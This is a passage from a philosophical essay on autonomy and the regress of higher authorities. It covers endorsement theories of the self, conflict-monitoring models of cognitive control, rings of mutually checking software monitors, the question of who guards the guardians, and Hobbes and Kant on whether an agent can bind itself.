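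Other philosophers reject premise 1 by giving up the search for a privileged attitude. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that Frankfurt's notion of satisfaction fails because it still depends on a person's attitudes to her own desires, and he proposes an objective test instead. Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, ties autonomy to how richly and broadly the agent views her decision. Clara would be more autonomous if she considered her friendships, her health and the other careers open to her, and no part of her mind would have to authorise the rest. This avoids the regress, but breadth doesn't seem quite the right quality. A nurse who stops a haemorrhage considers almost nothing except the wound, yet it would be odd to say she is barely governing herself.

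### Attitudes that support themselves

Bratman accepts that some attitudes represent the agent's own standpoint, and looks for one that needs no higher attitude to endorse it. His candidates are policies about what to count as a reason. A man might have a policy of giving his wish for revenge no weight when deciding how to treat his former business partner. Such a policy can also support its own role, because part of the policy is that it should guide his deliberation. Premise 3 is then false, since at least one attitude endorses itself.

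Bratman's policies get most of their authority from how they organise a person's life, since self-support would be worth little if any passing whim could have it. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, explains that these policies must meet rational demands such as consistency, and that they sustain agency that extends through time. Plans and policies refer back to earlier decisions and forward to later ones. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, compares these links to the continuity that makes someone the same person from year to year. He wants to explain self-governance without "a little person in the head who is pulling the strings".

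Bratman illustrates the importance of these links with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who cannot rank the values behind the two options. If he decides to stay and later decides to fight instead, each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself at both moments. But Bratman thinks that by switching he governs himself less over the whole period than he would have by sticking to his first decision. Bratman compares an agent who follows through on a plan to a group of people acting together, with the same person at different times as the participants.

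A self-supporting policy can still come from somebody else. A cult might train a recruit to treat the leader's word as decisive on every question, including whether to keep treating it as decisive. Most people would say that the leader governs the recruit, even though the policy is self-supporting and consistent with all his other plans, and even if it organises his life for decades.

The cult case does not restart the regress, because it doesn't require another endorsement. It shows that stopping the regress and excluding manipulation are separate problems, and Bratman could address the second by adding a condition about how the agent acquired the policy. The case also raises doubt about whether self-support gives a policy any authority, since the recruit's policy would organise his life just as thoroughly if it never mentioned itself. If a policy gets its authority from organising a life,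 it doesn't need any endorsement, including its own, and premise 2 is the one Bratman should reject.

Keith Lehrer stops the regress with a preference that applies to itself. Clara might prefer to have all the preferences she has, including this one, which leaves her with no unendorsed preference. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes a highest-order desire for wholeness and sufficiency that stops the regress in a similar way. Every desire counts as an instance of it, including the desire itself, so there is no room for a higher one.

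These proposals are logically in order, but applying to itself doesn't give something authority. A notice that reads "Everything on this board is official, including this notice" applies to itself, yet a prankster could have pinned it up. Lehrer's defender might add that Clara must have her preferences *because* she prefers to have them. That would exclude a hypnotist who keeps them in place by other means, but it wouldn't explain why she has the all-embracing preference. That preference can hardly be the original cause of itself, and if her upbringing caused it, the original problem returns.

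Laura Ekstrom's theory, which Whittingham summarises, allows a larger circle and so denies premise 4. Ekstrom takes the self to be a system of beliefs and preferences, where a preference is a higher-order desire that the agent formed in searching for what is good. A preference has authority if it coheres with the rest of the system. The beliefs and preferences support one another, like the answers in a crossword, and there is no top level. Such coherence is harder to fake than a single self-endorsing preference, though a thorough upbringing could produce it too. The theory also gives the wrong result when someone changes. If Clara has organised everything around music and one morning simply decides to give it up, her decision may be the first she has made for herself, even though it coheres with very little in her system.

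### A motive that no agent can disown

Velleman thinks all these candidates fail for the same reason. An agent can step back from a desire, a value or a policy and ask whether to be guided by it, so none of them can play the part of the agent who is asking. He looks for a motive that an agent cannot step back from, and proposes the desire to act for reasons. If Clara asks whether she should be moved by this desire, she is asking for a reason, so the desire is already motivating her question. She does not need to endorse the desire for it to count as hers, because she cannot step back from it.

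In *Self to Self*, Velleman makes a related claim about the understanding, the capacity with which a person thinks about anything. He compares it to the point between one's eyes from which one sees. A woman can look at that point in a mirror and call it "over there", but she is still looking from it. Similarly, she can think about her own understanding only by using it. Velleman takes this to be what Aristotle meant when he wrote that each person seems to be his understanding. For Velleman, an action is autonomous, roughly, when the understanding helps to motivate it. He doubts that people have an inner core that makes them who they are, and he does not think the understanding is one.

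A motive that every agent has at all times is the most promising place to end the regress, since it explains why no further questions arise. But such a motive is also present when self-governance fails. The unwilling addict acts for reasons throughout his search for a dealer. Buss and Westlund make this objection to a closely related candidate, the desire to be a self-governing agent. They argue that if a desire underlies everything an agent does, it cannot distinguish the actions she governs from those she doesn't.

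Velleman can reply that the desire to act for reasons has to be effective as well as present, and that agents who all have it can differ in how well it works. In a self-governed action, it adds its force to whichever motive the agent has most reason to follow, but in the addict it is too weak to make a difference.

But that reply seems to change the desire. The desire to act for *some* reason is very hard to lose, and the addict satisfies it, since his craving gives him a reason to find a dealer. Only a desire to act for the *best* reasons would oppose the craving, and people can lose or disown that desire and remain agents. Someone who takes a third drink against his better judgment may not care, for the moment, about doing what he has most reason to do. Velleman needs a single desire that agents cannot lose and that also favors better reasons over worse ones, and it is doubtful that one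 exists.

*Agency and Alienation* recommends abandoning the search. It traces Velleman's problem to the assumption that we must explain an action entirely by states inside the mind, such as beliefs and desires, and then find the agent among them. It proposes looking instead at the agent's place in the world. This removes the need for a special motive, but the difference between the addict and the rest of us still needs explaining.

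### How far an agent can stand apart from itself

Buss and Westlund trace the difficulty of stopping the regress to the two points of view that self-governance requires, that of the governing authority and that of the governed. They note that most animals cannot distance themselves from their motives, and that rational agents with the same limitation could not govern themselves either. But if an agent can distance herself from *every* attitude she has, whatever she uses to judge her motives is itself open to judgment. The regress ends only if there is a limit to how far she can distance herself from her own attitudes.

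They find no such limit in highest-order desires, value judgments, plans or any combination of them. The desire to govern oneself is the one attitude that seems impossible to disown, but it fails for the reason just given. This leaves the possibility that no attitude distinguishes an agent who has real power over her motives from one whose authority is only formal. They see this as a reason to consider theories based on responsiveness to reasons, though they reject those too.

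The limit on Clara's detachment may not have to be a particular attitude. A woman standing on a floor can lift either foot but not both at once, and that doesn't mean one of her feet is stuck. In the same way, Clara might be able to question any one of her attitudes while relying on others, but never all of them together. Her detachment would then still have a limit, even though none of her attitudes was permanently beyond question.

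This would explain how Clara can stop questioning on a given evening without arbitrarily refusing to continue. It would not show that the attitudes she relied on that evening were her own, because her mother may have supplied those too. One could say they are hers if she would keep them after examining them, which is close to Christman's test. But when she applies that test, she will again be using standards she is not examining at the time.

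## How a system can monitor itself without an overseer

Clara's difficulty was finding standards that were her own. A mechanical regress would arise even if it didn't matter whose standards they were. If nothing worked unless something else controlled it, a furnace would need a thermostat, the thermostat would need its own controller, and that controller would need another. A finite system would eventually run out of parts, so no finite system could control itself.

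Watt's governor is a counterexample to this version. The engine's own motion drives the governor, so nothing else has to operate it from moment to moment.

The regress argument is harder to dismiss when it is about checking. A governor can stick, and so can a device for detecting a stuck governor. If everything that can fail needs something else to check it, the last checker in any finite series goes unchecked.

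### The homunculus objection

Psychologists encountered the regress when they tried to explain how people control their attention. In the Stroop task, a participant sees the word "red" printed in green and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading is more automatic than naming colours, so the word interferes, but people mostly say "green". One explanation is that a central executive, a controlling part of the mind, notices the difficulty and directs more attention to the ink.

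An executive that can notice difficulties, remember instructions and decide what to do already has most of the abilities that needed explaining. It is a homunculus, a little man in the head, and we would still have to explain what controls its attention.

Daniel Dennett replied that homunculi are a problem for a theory only if they have all the talents they are supposed to explain. A theorist can divide a clever homunculus into several less clever ones, and divide those again, until each does something a simple machine could do. *Autonomy and adaptiveness* (Gaveau, Rockland and Mitter, 1994) cites a well-known proposal of this kind by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, in which intelligence arises from a society of "agents" that may have no intelligence themselves.

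To explain how a system monitors itself without an overseer, someone has to describe the simple parts that do the monitoring. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, objected that existing theories explained how control affects the rest of the mind but not what activates it, which left control as a homunculus that "just knows" when to intervene.

### A monitor that does not know the answer

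They proposed that the brain can estimate when it needs more control by measuring conflict, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, give the example of a driver waiting at a red light to go straight on. When the light for right-turning traffic changes to green, she feels an urge to drive off.

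Botvinick and colleagues worked with computer models in which each possible response is a unit with a level of activation, and units for incompatible responses inhibit each other. For two responses with activations *a*₁ and *a*₂ and mutual inhibition of strength *w*:

conflict = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × *w*

If *w* is 1 and each pair is counted once, two responses with activations of 0.9 and 0.1 have a conflict of 0.09. If both activations are 0.5, the conflict is 0.25. If either is zero, there is no conflict, however active the other response is. Three responses at 0.5 form three pairs, so the total conflict is 0.75.

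The formula meets criteria that the psychologist Daniel Berlyne had set out decades earlier. He wanted a measure that rises with the number and strength of the competing responses and is highest when they are evenly matched. But the formula is an imperfect measure of indecision, because two weak responses at 0.3 each score 0.09, the same as a clear preference of 0.9 to 0.1.

Computing a product takes no intelligence, and the unit that does it has no information about the task or which response is correct. The brain might not even need a separate calculation. In some network models, competing units feed a shared pool of inhibitory cells, which becomes more active when several units are active at once. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that a monitor could simply read the pool's activity.

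Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, compares a conflict monitor for speech to a smoke detector, which can signal a fire without any knowledge of what a fire is. In an older theory, each stage of speech production had a small monitor that compared the chosen word with the correct one. Critics asked why the speaker had not said the correct word if it was already available at that stage. A conflict monitor avoids this objection because it has no copy of the correct word.

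People with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, provide some evidence that speakers can detect errors in this way. They sometimes reject a word they have just said without being able to replace it. In a study that Nozari cites, such rejections were more common for errors of meaning (38%) than for errors of sound (8%). One patient, by contrast, reached the word "igloo" after several attempts and then went on correcting it.

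Conflict can also reveal a mistake after it has happened. People who respond in a hurry often press a button before they finish processing what they saw. As processing continues, the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still active, so conflict in the model peaks just after the error. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a signal, the error-related negativity, at about that time. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* calls the model attractive because nothing in it has to "know" that an error is occurring.

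However, this monitor cannot detect a confident mistake. If a participant has misremembered which button goes with which letter, he presses the wrong one without hesitation, the correct response never becomes active, and the conflict is zero. In a less extreme case, participants in an experiment had to wait two seconds before responding. Their errors produced no error-related negativity, presumably because the competition between the responses had ended before they pressed the button.

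### From conflict to attention

To complete the loop, the conflict signal has to change something. In the flanker task, participants see a row of five letters and press one button if the middle letter is S and another if it is H. SSHSS is harder than HHHHH because the outer letters activate the wrong response. The model has attention units for the left, centre and right of the row, which share a total input of 3. After each trial, it updates *C*, the input to the centre unit:

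*C*(next) = λ*C*(now) + (1 − λ)(α*E* + β)

*E* is the conflict added up over the trial. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly control changes, and α and β convert conflict into a level of attention. For this task, Botvinick and colleagues set λ to 0.5, α to 4.41 and β to 1.08.

Suppose *C* is 1.5, which leaves 0.75 for each side, and a hard trial produces a conflict of 0.4. The bracket comes to 2.84, so *C* rises to 2.17 and each side gets only 0.41, which means the outer letters will interfere less on the next trial. If the trial had been easy, with a conflict of 0.05, *C* would have fallen to 1.40 and attention would have spread out a little. This is closed-loop control like that of the car on the hill, with conflict in place of the shortfall in speed.

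The model reproduced a pattern that other researchers had found in people. After a row with conflicting letters, participants respond faster to another conflicting row but more slowly to a uniform one, as they would if they had narrowed their attention to the centre.

A model of the Stroop task with a similar loop reproduced the finding that mismatches between a word and its ink color slow people down less when they occur in 37.5% of trials rather than 12.5%. The model shows this effect because frequent conflict keeps attention on the ink color.

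A third model addressed how people slow down and become more accurate after an error, then return to normal over the next few trials. In this model, conflict reduces a background signal that prepares both responses, so each starts further from the threshold for action. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the tendency of neighbouring trials to have similar reaction times.

### How much the conflict model establishes

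These simulations show that the mechanism can produce the behavior, but not whether people's brains use it. Schmidt, Notebaert and Van Den Bussche (2015), in *Is conflict adaptation an illusion?*, point out that the experiments typically vary how often stimuli appear and in what order, so participants may be learning regularities that have nothing to do with conflict. Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014), in *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0*, had tested part of this objection with versions of three tasks that controlled for two kinds of learning. The effect of the previous trial appeared in all three, which suggests that attention contributes to it.

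Botvinick and colleagues also proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobe, responds to conflict. In one brain-imaging study of the Stroop task, this region was more active on mismatched trials when those trials were rare and participants' control was therefore weakest. This is what one would expect if the region detects conflict, because a region that exerted control should have been most active when control was strong. But *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks* describes a continuing debate about whether the region detects conflict or something else, such as the likelihood of an error. *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* objects that later versions of the model count so many things as conflict that the word has become practically useless.

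The argument against the regress doesn't depend on the outcome of these disputes, because a computer can run the model, and the model adjusts its own attention without a homunculus to decide when. But the model replaces only part of what the homunculus was supposed to do. Conflict determines how strongly control acts, but not what it favours, such as the ink or the middle letter. Botvinick and colleagues assume that the task instructions have already determined that. They also chose α and β, which set how much attention a given amount of conflict produces.

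### Monitors above monitors

A detector of this sort can also be useful outside the laboratory. Botvinick and colleagues describe a vehicle from the early 1990s that a neural network steered using a video camera. On an ordinary road, the network's output always formed much the same bell-shaped pattern. At a fork, the two possible paths activated conflicting outputs and the pattern changed. The system then signalled that it needed outside steering guidance, because it could detect the conflict but not resolve it.

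In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky divides a mind into an A-brain and a B-brain. The A-brain receives signals from the world and acts on it. The B-brain is connected only to the A-brain, and monitors and influences it in the same way. If a robot looks for a key on the desk, then in a coat, then on the desk again, its B-brain could detect the repetition and interrupt the search without any information about keys or coats. But it would not detect a problem if the robot methodically searched the wrong house. The B-brain's rule that repetition is bad would come from its designer. Minsky suggested that a C-brain could watch the B-brain, but the C-brain would then have no monitor.

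Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, explains why designers would want such layers. A single controller that handles every situation is very complicated, so it is often simpler to build several controllers for different situations and add a module that monitors the circumstances and switches between them. He calls this kind of higher-level work "meta-management", which includes monitoring, correcting and improving the controllers.

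Meta-management also regulates alarms, which an animal needs to make it freeze or flee before it has time to reason. Alarms have to rely on fast, possibly crude, pattern recognition, so they will sometimes react to a harmless shadow or miss a predator. Meta-management can adjust how easily an alarm interrupts other activities, so that a new driver learns not to brake whenever a leaf blows across the road. Sloman thinks that alarms have to be trainable because neither evolution nor human designers can anticipate every change in the environment. The system's standard then comes partly from its inherited design and partly from the feedback used in training.

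Meta-management can fail unnoticed when the system misperceives itself. Sloman treats introspection as a kind of perception, with the same potential for error. People may feel that they cannot be wrong about how things seem to them, which he compares to saying that a voltmeter cannot be mistaken about what voltage it reports. This is true even of a broken voltmeter. In principle, a further layer could check the self-observation, and another could check that layer, but Sloman notes that a system can have only so many layers in practice.

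Engineers use a simpler arrangement to manage large computer systems. In the early 2000s, IBM promoted "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and digestion. A program called an autonomic manager monitors another component, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at each step. Human administrators write the policy it follows. For example, if the policy for an online shop is that pages load within half a second, the manager might measure a load time of 0.9 seconds, work out that there are too few servers, and start two more. It would not react if the pages loaded quickly but showed the wrong prices, unless someone had told it to check prices. The manager can also break down. A second manager can watch it, but the last manager in any such series has nothing checking it.

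### A chain and a ring

Adding a monitor to the end of a series leaves the new monitor unmonitored. If every part of a system had a monitor, you could start at any part, move to its monitor, then to that monitor's monitor, and never have to stop. In a system of ten parts, you would return to a part you had already visited by the tenth step at the latest. A finite system therefore has either an unmonitored part or a circle of monitoring, which may be a single part that tests itself.

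Catriona Kennedy, whose work Sloman describes, used circular monitoring in software designed to protect a computer from intruders, partly inspired by animal immune systems. Several monitors watch the operating system and one another. After training, each can detect unusual behavior in the operating system, in any other monitor or in itself, and it repairs a faulty module by restoring the module's original code.

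In a chain of three monitors, A watches the operating system, B watches A, and C watches B. Suppose C develops a fault and reports that everything is normal whatever happens. Nothing watches C, so the fault remains. It does no harm at first because A and B still work. Months later, B fails in the same way, and C reports that B is normal. When A fails too, B raises no alarm, and an intruder can enter undetected.

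If A also watches C, the monitors form a ring. When C fails, A detects the fault and restores C's code. Even if A and C fail together, B can repair A, and A can then repair C. If working monitors always detect and repair faults, the ring recovers as long as one monitor still works. Kennedy's monitors all watch each other, so repairs need not travel round a ring, but in both designs an intruder has to disable every monitor at once.

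The example assumes that a broken monitor only fails to report problems. A monitor that raises false alarms could "repair" a healthy neighbour. The repair would do little damage if it used the correct original code, but an intruder who had replaced C's stored copies could make C install bad code in B. B could then do the same to A, and the bad code would spread round the ring along the same route as normal repairs.

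Even when the ring works perfectly, it can only return its members to their original state. If the original code contains a flaw, the monitors will restore it. If an intruder was already active during training, they may treat its behavior as normal. The monitors check one another against a standard set by the programmers, who supplied the code and chose the training, but none of them checks the standard itself. Monitors built to the same design may also miss the same problems. How much protection they give in practice has to be measured.

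### Control with no top level

Control without a highest controller may be common in nature, although a ring of identical programs is an unusual design and Sloman does not claim that anything like it occurs there. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch argued in 1945 that a nervous system need not rank its values. He described a small network of neurons that would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The network is not faulty, but it has no highest value that settles every choice. He called this arrangement a heterarchy, in contrast to a hierarchy.

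Engineers sometimes use "heterarchy" more loosely. Antsaklis calls his three-level spacecraft controller a heterarchy because parts on the same level can communicate directly, even though a pilot commands the whole system.

The philosophers William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich apply the stronger idea to living things. An organism has to obtain food, repair itself and move, and each of these activities must start and stop at the right time. Bechtel and Bich argue that many separate mechanisms control this timing, each by measuring some condition and acting on other mechanisms, and that none of them controls all the rest. For example, insulin lowers blood sugar and other hormones raise it, but no organ supervises them all.

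Each mechanism responds only to what it measures, so a danger that none of them measures well goes undetected. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide in the blood. Someone in a room full of nitrogen still breathes out carbon dioxide normally, so they may pass out from lack of oxygen without feeling short of breath. Natural selection produced this standard, which works well because too little oxygen and too much carbon dioxide occur together in most places where animals live.

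The monitors in Kennedy's ring check one another for faults, whereas McCulloch's network, with its circle of preferences, has no part that checks anything. If damage to a neuron reversed one preference, the network would choose differently without detecting the fault. A system can do without a highest controller, but it still needs parts that check for faults if it is to find its own.

### Guardians with interests

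Economists have faced the same problem with people, who may shirk on purpose. In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered two men who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man worked, so each is tempted to let the other lift more. The men can hire someone to watch them, but that person may shirk too, so Alchian and Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor.

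One solution is to let the monitor keep whatever money is left after everyone else has been paid. If a crew does $500 worth of truck loading a day and together earns $300, the monitor keeps $200. If she sleeps all afternoon and they do only $400 worth, she keeps $100. This gives her a reason to pay attention even though nobody is watching her.

A contract that gives the monitor whatever profit is left over ends the chain with an incentive instead of another monitor. The incentive works only for faults that cost her money. If she can save $50 a day by ignoring a dangerous ramp, the incentive gives her a reason to ignore it. If she is incompetent, she will lose money but may not find out why. The standard she applies is profit, and it comes from the contract.

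Leonid Hurwicz took the title of his 2007 Nobel lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guardians. Hurwicz helped found mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. Such rules achieve nothing unless someone enforces them. Enforcers make choices of their own, so a complete theory has to include them as players rather than assume that they enforce the rules automatically.

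A ring of guardians can solve this problem or make it worse. Suppose three inspectors audit one another. If each expects the others to report dishonesty, honesty is the safest course for all three. If each expects a complaint against a colleague to bring one in return, all three may prefer to stay silent. The ring's structure does not determine which pattern it settles into. Kennedy's monitors could not make a bargain to stay silent because they had no interests to bargain over. Among people, a ring may need at least one member who would report wrongdoing whatever the others did.

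The mechanical regress therefore does not prove that self-monitoring is impossible. A finite system can detect and correct many of its own faults, either with a simple detector that needs no operator or with parts that monitor one another in a circle. Whether the standard it applies is its own depends on where that standard came from and what the system can do about it, not on either of these mechanisms.

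## Whether an agent can bind itself without a higher authority

A gambler who has lost his savings vows on Sunday never to enter a casino again. By Friday he wants to go, and he tells himself that he can cancel the vow because he made it only to himself. If he had promised his sister, he would need her permission. Some casinos let a gambler sign a form asking them to turn him away, which gives their staff the right to stop him. The vow gives nobody else the right to hold him to it, so it is doubtful whether it binds him at all.

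A person who makes a vow to himself may endorse it completely, which would end the regress of endorsement, and he may monitor himself as carefully as a ring of monitors would. He can still wonder whether releasing himself from the vow would break any obligation.

### The case against binding oneself

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter available as Standard Ebooks' *Of Civil Laws*. A sovereign who can make and repeal laws can escape any law that troubles him by repealing it, and Hobbes thought that anyone who can be free when he likes is free already. He applied the point to everyone, concluding that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". The argument has two premises:

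1. Whoever imposes an obligation can lift it.
2. Nobody is bound by an obligation that he can lift whenever he likes.

If the gambler imposed the obligation on himself, he can lift it, so it does not bind him.

Hobbes used similar reasoning to find the top of a chain of authority. He argued that whoever has the right to dissolve a parliament also has the right to control it, and that the chain ends only with a sovereign whom no civil law binds. He held that sovereigns are still bound by the law of nature, which he called the eternal law of God, but they did not give themselves that law.

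Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, called Kant's idea of legislating for oneself absurd. She compared it to calling each of a man's decisions a majority vote of 1–0. She argued that legislation requires the legislator to have superior power, and that nobody has superior power over himself. She allowed that a person can frame his own rules and follow them until he learns of something better, but denied that this is legislating.

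Power alone does not confer authority, and *The Concept of Moral Obligation* (Alvarez and Ridley, 2007) offers a better explanation of what self-made rules lack. A law gives people a reason to act that is independent of the other reasons for and against the act. A rule someone makes for himself has to stay open to correction by those other reasons, or following it would be arbitrary. If the gambler's rule only sums up his reasons for staying at home, it gives him no further reason to stay there.

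This contrast is too sharp, because people often make rules to avoid weighing the reasons at a bad moment. The gambler could refuse to reconsider his vow on a Friday night and still review and correct it on a quiet Sunday.

In his 1784 essay on universal history, Kant wrote that man is an animal who needs a master when he lives among others. He thought that people want a law that limits everyone's freedom but are tempted to exempt themselves. The master must be another human being who also needs a master, so Kant thought the problem had no perfect solution. But his remark is about what makes people comply with a law, which is a separate question from whether they are obliged to. A gambler may need a doorman to keep him out of the casino and still be obliged to stay away when there is no doorman.

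### Kant's self-legislation and its paradox

Jean-Jacques Rousseau defined moral freedom as obedience to a law one prescribes to oneself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative* describes how Kant made this a property of the rational will. The will is free in a negative sense because it can act independently of outside influences, which for Kant included a person's own appetites and wish for happiness, and in a positive sense because it can act on its own law.

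In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who gives correct change because cheats lose customers follows a rule that depends on his wanting customers. A law of the will itself could not depend on any such desire, so it would have to hold for every rational being, and Kant thought that only moral laws do. The shopkeeper therefore has much less freedom than Hobbes's sovereign, because he cannot repeal the law against cheating when trade is slow.

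That answers Hobbes's first premise but makes it hard to see how the shopkeeper gave himself the law. Terry Pinkard, in his 2002 history of German philosophy, calls this difficulty the Kantian paradox. If an agent has a reason to adopt a law, that reason applied to him before he adopted any law, so he did not give himself that reason. If he has no reason, his choice of law is as arbitrary as a coin toss, which does not seem able to create an obligation.

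In "Autonomy Without Paradox" (2019), Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek deny that Kant faces this paradox. They argue that he never unequivocally says that agents give themselves the Moral Law, the basic principle of morality. Agents legislate only particular moral laws, such as the law against lying. The Moral Law is a principle of pure practical reason, and it neither needs nor allows any further foundation.

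On this reading, an agent who makes particular laws has a standard for making them, so his choices aren't arbitrary. He doesn't need a superior to issue the standard. Nobody enacted the principle that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, and people who reason by it are not obeying anyone. However, the agent does not bind himself at the most basic level, because he did not make the standard. A sceptic can also still ask why reason should contain a moral principle as well as logical ones.

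### Whether being an agent is enough

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, tries to find a lawgiver inside the agent. In a passage that Alvarez and Ridley quote from *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she says that the acting self concedes to the thinking self its "right to government". On her account, this authority is the source of obligation. Alvarez and Ridley object that she equivocates on "I", because the self that is obliged is no longer the self that imposes the obligation.

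Hobbes would also object that if the thinking self makes the law, it can repeal it, as a sovereign can. The division therefore explains at most how the gambler's acting self is bound. Kant noticed a similar puzzle in 1797 and also answered it by considering a person in two ways, as a free being and as part of nature. But he did not allow the free being to repeal the moral law at will.

Korsgaard's more ambitious claim is that certain principles constitute agency, so nobody could act without being committed to them. The rules of chess are constitutive in a similar sense, since someone who moves a bishop like a rook isn't playing chess at all. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, explains that Korsgaard takes moral principles to unify an agent so that what she does counts as her own action. On this account, anyone who pursues a goal must also value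 her capacity to set goals, and consistency then requires her to value the same capacity in others.

Paul Guyer argues that Korsgaard's account faces a regress. If a woman must keep her promises in order to be an agent, she can still ask why she should care about being one, just as a chess player can ask why he should play chess. A further commitment would raise the same question again. Guyer concludes that Korsgaard can stop the regress only by treating something, such as rationality or being an agent, as valuable in itself. Its value would then not ultimately come from the agent's commitment to it.

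Korsgaard can answer that no one can opt out of agency, as one can opt out of chess. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, which is part of being one. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines choosing agency from outside. But it doesn't follow that agency has authority over her because she can't escape it, just as a prisoner isn't obliged to stay in his cell because he can't leave.

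It is also uncertain how moral someone must be to count as an agent. Someone who never took the means to his ends would hardly count as acting, but a burglar who buys a ladder to break into a house does take the means to his end. Korsgaard needs to show that the burglar is committed to valuing the householder's choices as well as his own, which is the step that most needs defending.

### A machine that must be ethical

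Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, apply the Kantian view to machines. They distinguish autonomy from mere independence of human control. An independent robot might cook its owner's cat for dinner, but they argue that a truly autonomous machine could not behave unethically:

1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
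3. Ethical principles are necessary conditions for reasons to be coherent.
4. Therefore, no autonomous action is unethical.

They illustrate the first premise with hiccups. A man's hiccup has causes but no reasons. If he holds his breath because he has heard that it stops hiccups, he has a reason, though it need not be a good one.

The third premise depends on the idea that a reason which justifies an act for one agent justifies it for anyone to whom the reason applies. Hooker and Kim infer that an agent's reasons must be consistent with the assumption that everyone with those reasons does the same. A man who lies whenever deception is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies. Office workers told the Nazi police they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding, and their lie passes the test. They lied to avoid tipping off the police, and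 such lies would achieve that even if the police never believed them.

Anscombe objected that a test of this kind is useless without rules about how to describe the act. Hooker and Kim's example of a self-driving ambulance shows the problem. Its designer tells it to use the siren for a non-emergency patient travelling from one particular place to another between 9 and 10 a.m. Other drivers would hardly notice if every ambulance followed so narrow an instruction, so the instruction passes the test. Hooker and Kim reply that the designer has written many such instructions, and the real reason behind them all is to deliver patients faster. If every ambulance used its siren for that reason, drivers would ignore sirens.

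Their reply works when someone can identify the real reason. It is harder to apply to a neural network, because they classify the network's output as a cause of a robot's behavior, not a reason for it. They therefore require an autonomous machine to produce reasons too, and to test them by thought experiment. But a machine that can describe its own reasons might, like a person, describe them narrowly enough to excuse almost anything.

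Hooker and Kim also argue that an agent who violates someone else's autonomy contradicts himself. They reason that the victim could have the same reasons to violate the agent's autonomy, so the agent endorses a violation of his own decisions. However, a chess player can admit that her opponent has just as good a reason to checkmate her and still try to prevent it. A warlord can likewise believe that anyone strong enough to seize power has reason to do so, including his rivals, and make sure that they never get the chance. He recognises their reasons without deciding to let them win. His outlook is vile, but Hooker and Kim have not shown that it is incoherent.

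If they were right, a swindler's fraud would not be an action, just as a hiccup is not. Yet his reasons explain it, since he wanted the money and expected his victims to believe him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about personal autonomy accept that a villain can have it, and even Kant thought a rational being could have moral autonomy and fail to live by it.

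In *Autonomous Reboot*, White recounts Ryan Tonkens's argument that a truly Kantian machine would have to be free enough to act immorally sometimes, while machine ethicists want one that never does. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a "moral governor", a set of built-in rules to keep military robots within ethical limits. White replies that rules installed from outside could make a robot behave well but would not make it autonomous in Kant's sense.

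One of Hooker and Kim's principles might make an autonomous machine more dangerous. They hold that coercion does not compromise anyone's autonomy if it prevents only unethical behavior. Under this principle, a robot may grab a thief's arm, but it may not lock a tax evader in a closet, because that would also stop him from doing many ethical things. A powerful machine that followed the principle would have to decide which human plans were ethical, and it could restrain people because it had judged wrongly.

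It is also unclear whether the principles Hooker and Kim spell out protect the cat. Cooking a pet cat would interfere with its owner's plans, but a stray has no owner and apparently no plans of the kind they discuss. They say that similar reasoning yields other principles, and they admit that they offer a concept of autonomy, not an engineering solution. The concept gives little reassurance, because if a machine harmed people, they could say only that it had not been truly autonomous.

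### Limits on releasing oneself

The gambler's vow is not a moral law, so Kant's replies to Hobbes may not help him. But one can also question Hobbes's second premise. If the gambler had promised his sister instead, she could release him at any moment, but he would be bound until she did. Philosophers such as Daniel Muñoz and Janis Schaab have defended duties to oneself partly by arguing that people can release themselves from them. If so, the gambler could break his vow by entering the casino without first cancelling it.

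That would not restrict him much if he could cancel it on the doorstep. But releases between two people are subject to conditions. If the gambler got his sister drunk and she then released him, most people would say that the promise still stood. By the same standard, he might have to wait until he was calm to release himself, because a release granted during a craving might not count, especially if he made the vow to protect himself from such moments.

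Hobbes could ask who imposed that condition. If the gambler did, he can also remove it, so freeing himself takes only one extra step. If he did not, something other than his own will limits what he can do with his vow. The second answer is more plausible. People who make promises rely on shared rules about what counts as making, keeping and cancelling one, and no individual can change those rules just by deciding to. The gambler can use these rules, which he did not create, to bind himself.

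### A rule with no higher rule

Hobbes thought that shared rules need a ruler. He held that a long-standing custom becomes law only because the sovereign silently allows it, and stops being law when the sovereign objects. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected this view in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that silence amounts to consent only if the sovereign knows about the custom and has considered whether to stop it, which modern legislatures rarely do before the courts apply it.

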